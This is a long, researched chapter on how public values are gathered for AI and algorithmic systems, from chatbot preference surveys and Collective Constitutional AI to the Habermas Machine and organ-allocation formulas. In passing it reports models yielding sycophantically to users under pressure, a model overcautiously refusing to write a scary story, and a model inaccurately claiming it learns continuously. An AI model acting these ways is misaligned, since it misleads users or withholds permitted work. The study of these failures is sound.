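The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used a statistical method to sort them into three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America and France. The clusters differed mainly in the strength of people's preferences. People in the Eastern cluster favoured the young much less than those in the other two, while people in the Southern cluster favoured them more. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets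 and a stronger one for women and for fit people.

A German ethics commission had already ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues expected a backlash when a car killed a child, but they did not ask policymakers to give way to the public on this. The survey cannot show whether the commission or the public was right. Disagreement between countries also does not establish moral relativism, which a later section discusses.

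The most damaging criticism was that visitors had to choose which group to kill, so nobody could answer that the victims' sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about each factor separately, and randomly gave some of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those offered the third option chose equal treatment.

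In a reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They argued that the third would sound worse if it were described as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it, and on half of the questions the share choosing equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

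The reply also reported on 585,531 Moral Machine users who set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. On sex and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment. On age, most users still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated equally. The slider results are not decisive either, because each slider started at a position based on the user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. People seem to want equal treatment of the sexes when they are given that option, but their answers on age depend on how researchers ask the question.

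Even when a large majority favours equal treatment, its members may disagree about what that means. Paulo and Bigman argue in a later paper that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, and they prefer the term "impartiality". Suppose a car must hit either one child or two pensioners. Someone who ticked "treat equally" could have wanted the car to ignore age but count lives, which would save the pensioners, or to toss a coin, which would give both groups the same chance.

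### Preferences in live conversations

Hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, so researchers can ask them about behaviour they have just seen. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on topics they chose, many of them deliberately controversial. At the start of each conversation, they saw answers from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The sample included groups in Britain and the United States that matched the census, each with 300 people according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models.

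Survey participants largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, with an average score of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. Their survey answers correlated only weakly with how they later rated the same qualities in conversation, although Kirk and colleagues note that the task's design may be partly responsible.

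No model satisfied a majority. When American participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Rankings also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be noise, since the leading models also changed order in random samples of 100 people. But ratings still differed from person to person when seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

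Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose the model for everybody. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. Samples of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the population on average than representative samples of the same size, but non-white people fared worse. The project produced a public dataset rather than a revised model. Its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

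### When nobody offers the answer people want

People can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement. A religious user may want a reply that draws on their faith, but if all four candidate replies are secular, the user's choice won't show this.

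The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four replies to each. One reply was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, mostly along two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

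In every country, people's choices were spread widely along both scales, and the five national patterns looked similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries looked alike because the prompts were so ordinary. The World Values Survey finds large differences between countries, but its questions are about God, abortion and national pride. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, nearly all their replies were secular and favoured self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

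That figure overstates how badly the models suited people. The researchers focused on the two scales where an exploratory study had shown that people differed most. Their main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama reply, one of four options, which Americans had picked 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Omitting these choices also hid a difference between countries. With them restored, people's scores move towards self-expression, though in every country a substantial group remains on the security side.

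The survey did change how the researchers collected data. They found that standard training methods could barely learn any of the four sets of values from PRISM's original replies, because the replies were too similar. They then asked a single model to write four replies at once to "represent diverse values". The share of reply sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and training worked much better. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how far opinions differ on the same question.

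### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares it with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Participants did not read the Spec. They ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, and a language model ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

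On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure does not mean that 80% of people endorse the Spec. The ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have brought it closer to the participants, and another model might interpret the Spec differently. The figure also compares people with the Spec, not with one another. OpenAI left the disagreements among participants for future research.

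To turn the results into amendments, OpenAI had a model search for patterns in the disagreements and propose new wording, while a researcher separately read the responses and drafted proposals. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. They weighed risks that a person judging a single reply would not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. The more authority a rule has in the Spec, the less likely public input is to change it. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so unlike members of a standards committee, they had no chance to object.

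*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by releasing the criteria behind people's preferences. Participants in the same study had rated ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and some contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for Islamic context. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

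The researchers then tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, who ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. People ranked the reply that scored higher on the criteria above the other in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers again used the Borda count to combine the rankings, averaging each reply's position on people's lists. The scores predicted this combined ranking better than they predicted individual rankings, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

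The core version did as well as the full one on both measures. This is convenient for a developer who wants a short list, but it also means that a developer could not tell from either measure that a minority's criteria had been lost. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. They used the criteria to compare several GPT-5 models, and they recommend the criteria mainly for diagnosis and research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment as one of the forms of public feedback that the company is still investing in.

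### Reasons, information and real use

People's rankings of values reveal little about their reasons. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a qualitative study of AI practitioners, criticizes the survey by Jakesch and colleagues for this. Two patients might both rank privacy above performance for a clinic's AI system, one because insurers could see the data and the other because doctors should ask before using a patient's record. A ban on sharing data with insurers would satisfy the first patient, but the second would want a consent screen. The written explanations in Community Alignment and the criteria in CoVal reveal more, but nobody could ask the people who wrote them follow-up questions.

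Most respondents also knew little about the systems they judged. Jakesch and colleagues described each system in a few sentences, and the crowdworkers took a median of eight minutes to complete the whole survey. In OpenAI's study, people judged erotic content without having to consider children's safety. More time and information changed some participants' minds in the second study of lay people's fairness metrics. Kirk and colleagues add that deliberation in groups may produce different results from asking people one at a time.

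Preferences may change again once a system is in use. Awad and colleagues expected that views about self-driving cars could shift after the cars had killed real, identifiable people. None of these surveys measured the same people's views before and after a system came into use. A hospital could do so fairly cheaply, by asking patients at admission whether relatives may see their results and asking again after the diagnosis. If many patients changed their answers, a consent field filled in only at admission would be the wrong requirement, even if all of them had approved it.

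## Experiments in producing agreement

While surveys record existing opinions, a smaller group of studies has used software to find or write a text that most participants accept, and then measured the result. The two best known date from 2023 and 2024 and used language models far weaker than current ones.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly a thousand Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution that its Claude models used at the time. The two organisations wanted to see whether the public could supply one instead, and how a model trained on it would behave.

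For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues used a survey company to recruit 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because the company's tools did not track it. They also admitted only people who had recently both read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. But only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter excluded much of the public that the sample was supposed to represent.

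Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything.

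### Group-aware consensus

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using group-aware consensus, a score meant to stop a majority from overriding a smaller group. The software places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides them into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people in the raw data. For each statement, the software then estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplies these probabilities.

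Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 90% | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 100% | 60% | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 |

An ordinary vote would not distinguish A from B. Under group-aware consensus, A scores well above B because B divides the small group. But B and C get the same score, even though B has far more supporters, because the calculation does not include group size.

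The researchers kept every statement that scored at least 0.723. They set this threshold by working down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and they acknowledge that no "true" threshold existed. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass. If the software had found three groups, the same threshold would have required about 90% in each.

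The score protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements to form a cluster. Suppose patients with a hearing impairment make up 3% of each of two opinion groups. A statement that all of them reject and everybody else accepts would score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and pass easily.

The procedure left out questions on which the two groups disagreed. One of the researchers' starting statements put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the model has no instruction for when the two values conflict. Multi-winner voting could have given each side's principles a share of the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring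 partly answers this objection, since statement B fails despite 90% support, but it doesn't help the people with a hearing impairment in the last example.

### From statements to a trained model

The researchers made further choices after the vote. They merged similar statements by hand, partly because they didn't know how training would handle a long, repetitive constitution. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* concedes that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. The team also rewrote each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

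The public constitution has 75 principles, against 58 in Anthropic's, and about half the concepts appear in both. It puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it describes desirable behaviour more often than it forbids undesirable behaviour. Participants largely agreed. On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Vague wording probably contributed to this. For example, few people would object to the principle "Choose the response that is most acceptable", but it would be hard to test whether a system follows it. Huang and colleagues warn that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it.

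They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model and the standard one did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less stereotyping on all nine dimensions of a bias test. Human raters found the two about equally helpful, but rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely statistically significant.

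Individual conversations show more of the principles' effect. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model declined to take a view, while the public model explained the evidence that the landings were real. This fits the public's emphasis on facts. But one of the public principles was "Choose the response that is least scary," and the public model refused to write a scary story about death, which the standard model wrote. Participants who agreed with that principle may have been thinking of threats, and probably few of them wanted to prevent scary stories. Another principle favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model answered, more accurately, that its training determined its answers.

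The researchers wrote the prompts behind these examples to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often such answers occur. None of the numerical tests measured whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, although some of the public principles had little to do with those prompts, and describes this as probably a mistake. An early version of the training rewarded harmlessness so heavily that the models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous responses. The team fixed this by changing the weight on that part of the data. Participants did not vote on the weight, although it affected the models' behaviour more than the team had expected.

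Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI also changed its Model Spec in response to a 2025 survey about it, but company staff again decided which changes to adopt. Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution itself and treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, objects that such a thorough document seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

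### The Habermas Machine

Participants in the Polis process voted on one another's statements but did not deliberate, so the process could mainly identify agreement that already existed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to create agreement. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and a later section covers his theory of discourse.

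The system contains two models, both fine-tuned from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. The first generates many candidate "group statements" from the participants' opinions. The second, a personalised reward model, predicts how each participant would rank these drafts. The software then combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that, unlike the Borda count, cannot be distorted by near-duplicate drafts.

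In a typical session, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spent about five minutes privately writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words. They rated and ranked the statements the system produced, then privately wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the participants also ranked. They then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. A full round took about 15 minutes.

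The experiments involved 5,734 British adults in total. Most came from a crowdsourcing platform, but the researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the United Kingdom.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). But the mediators were ordinary participants, and their groups had no chance to criticise a draft. The experiment shows that the machine writes somewhat better summaries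 than briefly trained amateurs, but it does not test the machine against a professional mediator who can ask questions and return with a new proposal.

Criticism improved the machine's statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time, depending on the experiment. To test whether people simply favour a text they have worked on, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everybody wrote criticisms, but a version of the machine that had not been given them produced some of the new statements. Groups still ranked the statements that drew on their criticisms higher.

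The researchers also asked people for their positions before and after the session. They measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side. A group of five split three to two scores 20 percentage points, and if one dissenter changes sides, the score rises to 60. Mediated groups became less divided, but groups whose members exchanged opinions directly did not. Support for the majority position tended to grow. In the citizens' assembly, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial questions, and the researchers found no sign that bias in the machine explained these shifts.

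*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses other chatbots that try to make people's views more moderate. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferred to a chatbot that sounded confident. The same uncertainty applies to the dissenter in the group of five. Asking people again a month later, and asking which argument changed their mind, would help show whether they had reconsidered.

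People who agree on a broad statement may still disagree on a design requirement based on it. A hospital could use the machine to write statements specific enough to test, but the published experiments concern public policy questions and don't show whether people would still agree at that level of detail.

### What critics say about machine-made agreement

Two critics questioned the machine's purpose in 2025. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports Volpe's argument that software that searches for maximum endorsement may conflict with "communicative autonomy", because participants must be able to contest how the system represents them. Volpe also argued that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised with consensus as its goal. Palomo Hernández argued that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.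 For instance, a designer who rewards endorsement has decided that a statement everyone can accept is better than an accurate list of their disagreements.

Minority views may also disappear from the text. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support AI-assisted deliberation in *Position*, but they cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), among others, for the finding that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints. The Habermas Machine seems to do better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, reports that the machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that its revised statements gave minorities more than their share. Minorities may have gained weight because people who dislike a statement have more to criticise. However, outside raters found no significant difference between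 the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

These findings do not contradict one another, because pasting consultation responses into an ordinary chatbot is different from using the Habermas Machine. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of their system to see what mattered, they found that the simulated election among drafts contributed most to the statements' popularity. An ordinary summary has no such step. Including a minority's view in the text also doesn't answer Volpe's argument, since dissenters may still object to how the system has phrased it.

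The voting rule, one of the choices that Palomo Hernández lists, is easy to inspect because it is a separate component. A group could also adjust it to give minorities more weight, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to considering only the most dissatisfied participant. The reward model is harder to inspect. If it predicts the preferences of people who write standard English more accurately than those of other people, the simulated election will misrepresent some voters' preferences under any voting rule. Participants rank the finished statements themselves, which is a partial safeguard, but they can choose only among drafts the system shows them.

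BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the statistics are sound and argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. In the experiments, each participant interacted with the machine privately. This protects quiet people from dominant speakers, such as the two who controlled one of the EARN teams. It also means that a doctor, for example, would never hear a patient explain why a relative must not see the file.

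Zaghouani proposes a design that would keep more of the conflict visible. Every draft would include a line listing the value conflicts it leaves unresolved and link its phrases to the contributions behind them. Participants could challenge any clause, and members of underrepresented groups would get more challenges than others. People would have to ratify the result and could veto it. Zaghouani presents the design as a blueprint that researchers still have to test.

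### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

How people choose can also change which principle they prefer. John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Weidinger and colleagues tested a version of this idea for AI in 2023, in five studies with 2,508 participants.

In one version, each participant joined a group that harvested trees for wood. Some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. Participants chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could maximise the total harvest by working mostly in the dense fields, or it could help the members who were worst off. Participants who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Neither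 their attitude to risk nor their politics adequately accounted for the difference.

In a later round, participants learned how the assistant would affect them, so some had a selfish reason to switch. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their original choice. This suggests that choosing behind the veil can produce lasting choices, at least within an experiment.

People chose between the same principles whether or not they knew their position. A company consulting its users could therefore increase support for either principle by deciding what to tell them before they choose. The experiment doesn't show that the choice made behind the veil is the right one. That depends on whether Rawls was correct to regard ignorance of one's own position as a fair starting point, and counting people's choices can't settle that.

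The veil would also be harder to use outside a game. The hospital could ask people to choose a rule on access to files before telling them whether to imagine themselves as the patient or the daughter. But a patient with abusive relatives already knows about the abuse, and that knowledge is a good reason to invite them. A hospital that used the veil would need to collect such experiences first and share them with everyone.

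### Making disagreement visible

Several projects in 2026 have moved away from agreement as the goal. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that chatbots create a false consensus one conversation at a time. Training on human preferences tends to make language models agree with whoever is talking to them. Suppose one user tells the hospital's assistant that families should hear every diagnosis, and another says only the patient should. If the assistant agrees with both, its answers together cover both views, but neither user has encountered the other's view.

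They propose a score for what a model does when a user presses it to agree without offering a new reason. For each reply under pressure, the score is

*S* × *G* × *R*,

where *S* is 1 if the reply marks the limits of the view it expresses and 0 if not, and *G* is 1 if it names an opposing view or contrary evidence and 0 if not. *R* is 1 if the model holds its position with reasons or changes it for a good reason, 0.5 if the change has mixed causes, and 0 if the model simply gives in. The Pluralistic Repair Score is the average over all such replies. In their example, a user plans to put an emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and the model advises against it. The user replies that it is being too cautious, and the model says that going ahead makes sense. This reply scores 0 on all three factors.

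The researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, money and personal relationships. They tested all of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of them on GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken both. Under pressure, Claude moved towards the user's view in 73% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81%. Both models kept their position most often when the facts could be checked, and yielded most on personal and professional questions.

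The rest of the results are less reliable. Three trained annotators judged that only 18% of Claude's changes of position had a principled basis. But the users' second messages were designed to contain no new evidence or argument, so a low figure is unsurprising. The annotators also had to count ambiguous cases as giving in, which may exaggerate how often the models did. Claude's reported average score of 0.21 does not fit the scoring formula. A reply scores above 0 only if it marks the limits of its view, which 11.6% of Claude's replies under pressure did, so the average could not exceed 0.116. The figures for how often the models moved towards the user do not depend on this formula and are more useful evidence.

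Vishwarupe and colleagues recognise that their score depends on what counts as a good reason, which people can dispute. One annotator might accept a user's lived experience as grounds for a change, while another might accept only published research. The researchers suggest reporting the score under several stated standards, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the standard.

Groups of AI agents can also agree too easily. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes "artificial consensus", in which agents that are supposed to represent different values converge on the same policy. Using a different language model for each perspective significantly reduced this convergence in both scenarios the researchers tried. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes over data centres, gives two simulated participants the same evidence, lets the second respond to the first, and summarises their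 exchange in a table.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to public policy, and is designed around needs that UN stakeholders had expressed to the United Nations University. The user enters a policy scenario, and either a language model or the user lists the affected groups, each with its own value system. Agents playing these groups then make proposals and object to one another's arguments. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. This resembles the IETF's rule that a group must deal with objections instead of outvoting them. A proposal counts as agreed only if it survives the objections. Otherwise the system reports the disagreement as a finding, with the reasons for each position and an assessment under standards such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

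Such a report could help the hospital prepare a workshop. It might show that relatives and patients accept the same consent screen for different reasons, or that nobody had thought about patients who need an interpreter. But the agents only imitate stakeholders, and any group left off the original list is absent from the whole debate. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a consultation with the population. They publish no data on whether the simulated positions match those of real people, or on whether policymakers who read the reports make different decisions.

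## Deployed systems whose values were settled with stakeholders

Few of the experiments described so far led to a system that makes decisions about people. In the United States, scoring formulas set the order in which patients are offered donated kidneys and lungs, and patients, doctors and officials argued over those formulas for years. The formulas are fixed, and anyone with the inputs could calculate a score by hand, although some inputs are statistical estimates of survival. A food charity in Pittsburgh and the welfare department in Amsterdam consulted people about systems that used machine learning.

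### Kidneys: years of life against age

David Robinson tells the story of the kidney allocation formula in his book *Voices in the Code*. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) summarises his research, for which he read policy documents and interviewed ten experts, including the surgeon who chaired the committee behind the formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the non-profit UNOS ran for the government, sets the rules. The old rules relied mainly on waiting time, so a kidney from a young donor could go to an elderly patient who would not live long enough to use it fully, while a young patient might get an old kidney and soon need another.

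UNOS began a review in 2003. The committee's first idea was to rank patients by "life years from transplant", the extra years each could expect to live with the kidney. A public forum in Dallas in February 2007 drew about 200 people in person and another 150 by phone or web, according to the blog post *Kidney Allocation and Age* (2007). A 2008 proposal based on this idea would have consistently favoured younger patients.

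The proposal would have disadvantaged older patients, and one objection went beyond self-interest. A patient with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, pointed out that healthy habits had kept their kidneys working longer. Under the proposal, those habits would have lowered their place on the list, because the patient would be older when their kidneys failed.

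Better matching could not have removed the conflict. VoxEU's *Choice and outcomes in deceased donor kidney assignment* reports economists' estimate that redistributing kidneys among the same recipients would add only about six months of life per transplant. A gain of about five years would require giving the kidneys to younger, relatively healthy people who would have lived longer without a transplant anyway, and the most urgently sick would go without.

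The committee then proposed a compromise in which a fifth of the kidneys would go to the candidates likely to live longest and the rest to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that using age so explicitly would break the Age Discrimination Act, which applies to programmes that receive federal money. The committee dropped age matching in 2011. Slides UNOS (2013) prepared for its board show how many years of life each option would have gained in simulations.

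| Option | Simulated gain in life-years |
|---|---|
| Rank by life years from transplant | 25,794 |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 |
| Age matching only | 14,044 |
| Longevity matching only | 8,380 |

In June 2013 the board adopted a version of the last option, which kept about a third of the gain expected from the first idea. Under the rules that OPTN (2013) announced, the 20% of adult candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the best 20% of kidneys. Waiting time remains the main factor for other candidates. Age still counts, but only as one of four factors in the survival estimate, along with time on dialysis, diabetes and previous transplants. The American Society of Nephrology's *Improvements to the Kidney Allocation System* told patients that even a 50-year-old could be in the top 20%.

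Two other changes dealt with fairness among patients of all ages. Waiting time now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if a doctor refers them for a transplant years later. Patients whose antibodies rule out many donors get extra points on a sliding scale.

The new rules took effect in December 2014 and most clearly affected this last group. The *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report* says the transplant rate for highly sensitised Americans rose from 2.4% to 13.4% in the first year, and their median wait fell from more than 19 years to 3.2 years. Suitable kidneys often had to travel further. The share of shipped kidneys that spent more than 24 hours on ice rose from 21.4% to 29.2%, and the risk that a kidney would be slow to start working also rose, but survival of the transplanted kidneys at six months did not change.

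The results on race were mixed. Early studies found more transplants among Black patients and other minorities, according to the review *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Among 439,455 adults who started dialysis between 2015 and 2019, 20.7% of white patients and 20.5% of Black patients joined the waiting list. After adjusting for other differences, however, *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* found that Black patients were 14% less likely to join, and the formula cannot help patients whose doctors have not put them on the list.

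*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (Charnaya, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that waiting times rose for children of all races. HCPLive (2026) reports that candidates over 65 still get far fewer transplants than younger ones. Abandoning the life-years plan therefore did not give older patients equal access.

Patients could speak at the forums and send comments, but the board voted, and federal law had already excluded one of the options. Robinson thinks public input produced better consensus on a fair process and shaped participants' opinions. He also says that legal and political authorities set limits on that input.

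### The race adjustment

The new system relied on waiting time, which for patients not yet on dialysis starts only when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories calculate this estimate from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, the standard formulas also raised the result for patients recorded as Black. The 2009 version multiplied it by 1.159.

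Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment. The patient recorded as white can start accumulating waiting time. For the patient recorded as Black, the laboratory multiplies 18 by 1.159 and reports 20.9, so that patient can't start accumulating time until their kidneys get worse.

For about two decades, kidney specialists accepted an adjustment for race in the formula for estimating kidney function. It came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, higher creatinine than white participants with the same measured kidney function. Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever causes the difference, and that the adjustment delayed care for people who already had less access to it. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a formula without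 race. OPTN banned race-based estimates for transplant candidates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and correct their waiting time. AlloCare's *Black kidney candidates are receiving waiting time modifications* describes the corrections as helping patients get the organs they need.

Specialists reached this agreement in good faith and on published data, but their profession later judged it to be wrong. They changed their minds about whether a patient's race was an acceptable input and about who was harmed by its use, not because anyone had found a mistake in the arithmetic. The adjustment had fitted the averages in the original studies, and the formula that replaced it tends to underestimate kidney function somewhat in Black patients. The patients who lost waiting time had little say in the original agreement.

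### Lungs: weights from pairwise comparisons

Robinson observes that debates about equity in kidney allocation distracted from the boundaries of organ-sharing areas. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over those boundaries. A lung available just across the border in New Jersey would have gone to somebody there, even if that person needed it less. UNOS replaced the areas with circles around each donor hospital, but the circles also had boundaries. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, give the example of a very sick candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor, who could not move ahead of a healthier one 249 miles away.

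OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee therefore designed a single score out of 100 in which distance is one factor among several. To decide how much each factor should count, it used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into weights. Participants see two factors at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats the answers as ratios, so if somebody rates urgency as twice as important as biology and four times as important as distance, and biology as twice as important as distance, the weights must be in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. People's answers are rarely this consistent, so the software finds the weights that best fit all of them.

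*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the exercise, spending an average of eight minutes on it. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% of participants. Patients made up 31%, more than their usual share of commenters on OPTN's proposals. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and advised it to read the comments alongside the numbers.

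The groups disagreed on some points. When participants weighed only urgency against survival after the transplant, the general public gave survival 64% of the weight, while hospital staff gave it 44%. Staff at organ recovery organisations ranked priority for people who had once donated an organ first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The main results give six groups equal weight so that hospital staff do not dominate, which is a decision about how much each group's views should count.

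The committee did not adopt the result unchanged. The table compares the weights implicit in the old rules, the weights from the exercise, and those in the score introduced in March 2023 and in its current revision.

| Factor | Old rules | Community exercise | 2023 score | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival on the waiting list) | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Survival after the transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.61% |
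| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.17% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.89% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% | 5% | 4.72% |
| Distance and ease of transport | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

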